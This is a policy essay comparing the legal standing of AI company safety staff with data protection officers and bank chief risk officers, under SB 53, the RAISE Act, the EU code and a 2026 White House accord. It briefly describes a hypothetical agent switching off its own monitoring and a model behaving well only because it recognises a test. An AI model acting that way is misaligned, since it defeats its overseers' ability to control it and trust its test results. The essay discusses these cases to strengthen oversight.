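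From 2027, California's attorney general must publish annual anonymised totals of the employee reports his office has reviewed. The totals should show whether anyone uses this route, but a low number would be hard to interpret. It could mean that staff see few catastrophic dangers, that they resolve them inside the company, that few people meet the narrow definition of a covered employee, or that those who do are still afraid to report. The attorney general could make the figures more useful by also publishing how many people complained of retaliation after reporting.

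## Rules for the role itself: AI compared with banking and data protection

Whistleblower laws help an employee after she has reported a danger, but they don't give her a budget, access to the board or any say over a release. In data protection and banking, the law grants some of these things to people who check their own employer. AI law mostly regulates the company, through published safety documents, incident reports and, in Illinois from 2028, outside audits. It lets the company decide how much power its safety staff have, although an EU code of practice partly defines their role.

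### The data protection officer

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. It requires public bodies, and companies that handle personal data in certain risky ways, to appoint a data protection officer. She advises her employer on the law, checks whether it complies and deals with the regulator. Article 38, *Position of the data protection officer*, sets out her rights:

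- Her employer must involve her in good time in every issue concerning personal data, and give her the resources and access she needs.
- Nobody may instruct her on how to do the job.
- Her employer may not dismiss or penalise her for doing it.
- She reports directly to the highest level of management.
- She may have other duties only if they create no conflict of interest.

A data protection officer can't block anything, and she has a duty of confidentiality. But cooperating with the regulator is one of her legal tasks, so her employer isn't allowed to punish her for it. Tomek Korbak had no such protection when he dealt with METR for OpenAI.

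Courts and regulators have enforced these rules. A German company, Leistritz, dismissed its data protection officer during a reorganisation because it wanted to outsource her work. German law is stricter than the GDPR and allows such a dismissal only for a serious reason, and the lower German courts did not consider a reorganisation serious enough. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice let Germany keep its stricter rule. Microsoft would have found it much harder to close its Ethics and Society team if the team's members had had this protection.

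In the same year, Berlin's data protection authority fined part of an e-commerce group €525,000 because its data protection officer also managed two companies that processed its customers' data, so he was checking his own decisions. By that standard, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, a post the company created voluntarily, would probably have a conflict of interest too if the officer also helps lead the research. Companies that fail to involve their data protection officer properly risk fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, according to lawyer Thomas Helbing's commentary *Position of the Data Protection Officer*.

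In 2023, 25 data protection authorities investigated how the rules for data protection officers worked in practice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported that most officers received no instructions, had the means to do their job and had their advice followed fairly often. But too many lacked resources, independence or access to top management. Privacy Laws & Business, a specialist publisher, adds that some employers gave their officers extra tasks that led to conflicts of interest.

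These results may be somewhat too favourable, because most responses came from organisations, which have a reason to reassure an authority that can fine them. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations submitted 15,108 of the 17,490 responses and the officers themselves submitted 2,382.

### The chief risk officer

The US Federal Reserve adopted its rules on chief risk officers in 2014, after the financial crisis. *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), in the Code of Federal Regulations, applies them to companies that own banks and have at least $100 billion in assets. Another part of the Code sets the same pay and reporting rules for bank-owning companies with $50 billion to $100 billion in assets.

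The officer must have experience of managing risk at large, complex financial firms. She oversees the limits on how much risk the company takes, and reports weaknesses and new dangers to the board's risk committee. She answers directly to both this committee and the chief executive, so the chief executive can't easily keep her findings from the directors. Her pay must be consistent with an objective assessment of risk, which should rule out a bonus that depends mainly on how much the bank lends.

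The risk committee must work only on risk. It must meet at least quarterly and keep full records, and its chair can't have worked for the company in the previous three years. The rules don't protect the officer from dismissal, though a chief executive who fired the officer would probably have to explain the decision to the committee and the bank's supervisors.

Appointing a chief risk officer doesn't by itself make a bank safer. In *The Hazards of Expert Control* (2017), the sociologists Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied the years before the 2014 rules, when many banks created the post. The banks' holdings of new and untested derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset) then rose sharply. One explanation is that the officers favoured derivatives because they wanted the best return for a given level of risk. In a press release from the American Sociological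 Association, Pernell said the officers reduced the financial cushions that protected the banks. Other managers may also have become less careful because managing risk was now the officer's job.

Studies that measured the officer's standing give more encouraging results. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored US banks on the strength and independence of their risk staff, including whether the chief risk officer was a senior executive and how her pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and were less exposed to extreme losses. Careful banks may be more willing to give their risk staff power, so the officers may not have caused all of the difference. Still, the two studies together suggest that an AI company would gain little from a chief safety officer whose bonus depended on launches.

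The rules also need someone to enforce them. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022, as Fortune reported. In May 2022, examiners found serious weaknesses in its board, risk management and internal audit. The bank ended the year with 31 unresolved findings, according to the Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision. Supervisors were still drafting an informal enforcement agreement when the bank failed. They had rated its risk management satisfactory every year from 2017 to 2021, and supervisory staff told the reviewers that they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks.

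### What AI laws require of the company

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or tell an authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the law doesn't require any particular arrangement, so a company could comply by writing that its head of research makes every safety decision.

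New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks and sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois will be the first state to add annual independent audits, starting in 2028. Apart from protecting whistleblowers, none of the three laws appears to define the powers of safety staff or give them job security.

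The difference is clearest when the rules are set against the five features of independence:

| Feature | Data protection officer | Chief risk officer | Head of safety at an AI company under US state law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Highest level of management | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Company decides |
| Decision rights | Advice only | Oversees risk limits, with no explicit veto | Company decides |
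| Freedom to publish | Confidential, but deals with the regulator | Not covered | Company decides |
| Budget | Employer must provide resources | Company must have processes to keep risk staff independent | Company decides |
| Protection from dismissal | Yes, for doing the job | Not covered | Only as a whistleblower |

The state laws may still strengthen the position of safety staff indirectly. If a manager wants to skip a test, the tester can point out that the company promised to run it in its published framework and that breaking this promise is now illegal. An outside auditor may also ask her what happened. But she has much less to rely on if she thinks the framework itself is too weak, and the company can rewrite it if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

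### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from July 2025, describes one way to meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, and companies that don't sign must still meet the duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

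The code comes closer than any of the state laws to defining the role of safety staff. Companies that sign must assign clear responsibility for overseeing, managing and monitoring systemic risks, and for checking that this work is adequate. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. OpenAI's Superalignment team, for example, was short of computing power.

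The code also describes a structure that is presumed adequate. A board committee or another independent body oversees the risks, and an executive such as a chief risk officer, who may not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the work. OpenAI's arrangement since July 2026 fits this structure poorly if the executive responsible for monitoring is Mia Glaese, who runs both research and safety. But OpenAI may have given that responsibility to someone else, and a company can also use a different structure if it can justify it to the AI Office.

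The code is weaker than the GDPR on job security. The GDPR forbids companies from dismissing a data protection officer for unwelcome advice, but the code has no such rule for safety officers. It does list independence for safety staff, and no retaliation against workers who inform the authorities, as examples of a healthy approach to risk.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

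The frontier AI safety accord, whose text appears in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, asks for four layers of checks. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do and whether the models try to break into other systems. They should "empower an internal team" to make sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of these people.

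"Empower" is the most promising word for safety staff, but the accord does not specify what powers the team should have. A company could let the team stop a release or only let it comment on the release by email.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates they agreed:

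| What each company will do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and schedule for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Bring in minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet as a committee and check that it is keeping to the accord | 31 January 2027 |

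Some of these commitments will be easy to meet. Companies that already have safety teams could name one of those teams. They have to hire an auditor by the end of the year, but the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The last commitment is weaker still, since companies only "will aim" to have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies also write their own minimum standards.

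In October the government's task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The accord also leaves open whether its measures will become law. To make them law, Congress would have to define "independent" and decide what happens to a company that ignores its auditor.

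### Three lines of defence, internal audit and ethics boards

The accord's layers resemble an arrangement that many banks use, known as the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, adapted it for AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023). It divides responsibility for risk among three groups:

- Researchers and product teams manage the risks of the systems they build.
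- Separate risk and compliance staff advise these teams, monitor them and challenge their decisions.
- Internal auditors check whether the whole arrangement works and report to the board.

Suppose that engineers test a new agent and see it switch off its monitoring in 2 of 1,000 trials. The risk staff compare this with the company's limit of 1 in 1,000 and ask for a delay. The internal auditors examine the company's last 12 launches rather than retesting the agent. They find that in three of them, engineers changed the model between its final safety test and its release, and they report this to the board.

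In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function*, Schuett argues that internal auditors could find practices that don't work, give directors a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. This could be useful at OpenAI, where the board's safety committee depends on managers for most of its information. Under the audit profession's standards, the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of internal audit. Adopting the same rule for the head of safety would stop a chief executive from dismissing that person without the board's approval, even where employment is at-will.

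Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practice. The last problem may be the most serious in AI, because an auditor can easily confirm that a test took place but may not be able to tell whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised the test.

*How to Design an AI Ethics Board*, by Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, discusses another kind of oversight and sets out five choices: what the board is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions and what resources it has. Google's short-lived external council could only give advice. Meta's Oversight Board, which is funded through a separate trust, can overrule the company's decisions about individual posts. An AI company could give a similar board the power to delay releases, but that would be a much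 larger concession, since restoring a deleted post costs Meta almost nothing.

These proposals rest mainly on experience in other industries. No study has compared AI companies that have adopted them with similar companies that haven't. The case for internal audit is still fairly strong because it is cheap, companies already know how to do it, and it would give directors information they now lack.

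### Cost, box-ticking and unsettled science

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for large companies. If an audit team of 20 people cost $10 million a year, that would be 2% of revenue for a company just reaching the $500 million threshold in the state laws, and 0.02% for one with $50 billion. Delay could cost much more, because safety staff who can hold up any release will sometimes hold up a safe one. A small developer would also struggle to keep its engineers, risk staff and auditors separate, which is a good reason to exempt it.

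Box-ticking, the "symbolic compliance" that Deng and colleagues warn about, is a more serious worry. The research on chief risk officers suggests that appointing an officer for show could be worse than having none, if engineers stop worrying about risk because they think she is handling it. Regulators can reduce this danger by examining particular decisions, for example by asking for every case in which a safety officer recommended a delay and finding out what the company did next. The voluntary accord is more vulnerable to empty compliance than the banking rules because it lets an employer choose and replace its own auditor.

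The third objection is that the science isn't ready. Banks can count their losses and have had decades to learn which loans go bad. AI developers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is dangerous. If a law had made quick tests of biological knowledge the standard in 2023, companies might now be spending money on tests that, as Anthropic found, provide very little information.

This is a good argument against writing detailed technical tests into law, but a weaker one against rules for the role. Article 38 of the GDPR sets out whom the data protection officer reports to and what her employer may not do to her, without defining a secure database. Lawmakers could settle the same matters for a head of AI safety while researchers still disagree about the tests.

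The unsettled science affects how much power a head of safety should have. If she had a legal veto and no agreed standard, she could block a useful model on a mistaken hunch, and a court would have little to judge her by. Protecting her advice carries less risk. Lawmakers could require large developers to let her report directly to an independent board committee, and forbid them to dismiss her for what she tells it. The company could still release the model over her objection, but the directors would know she had objected. It could also still dismiss her for incompetence, though with so few agreed standards, it might be hard to prove that she was incompetent and not just giving unwelcome advice.
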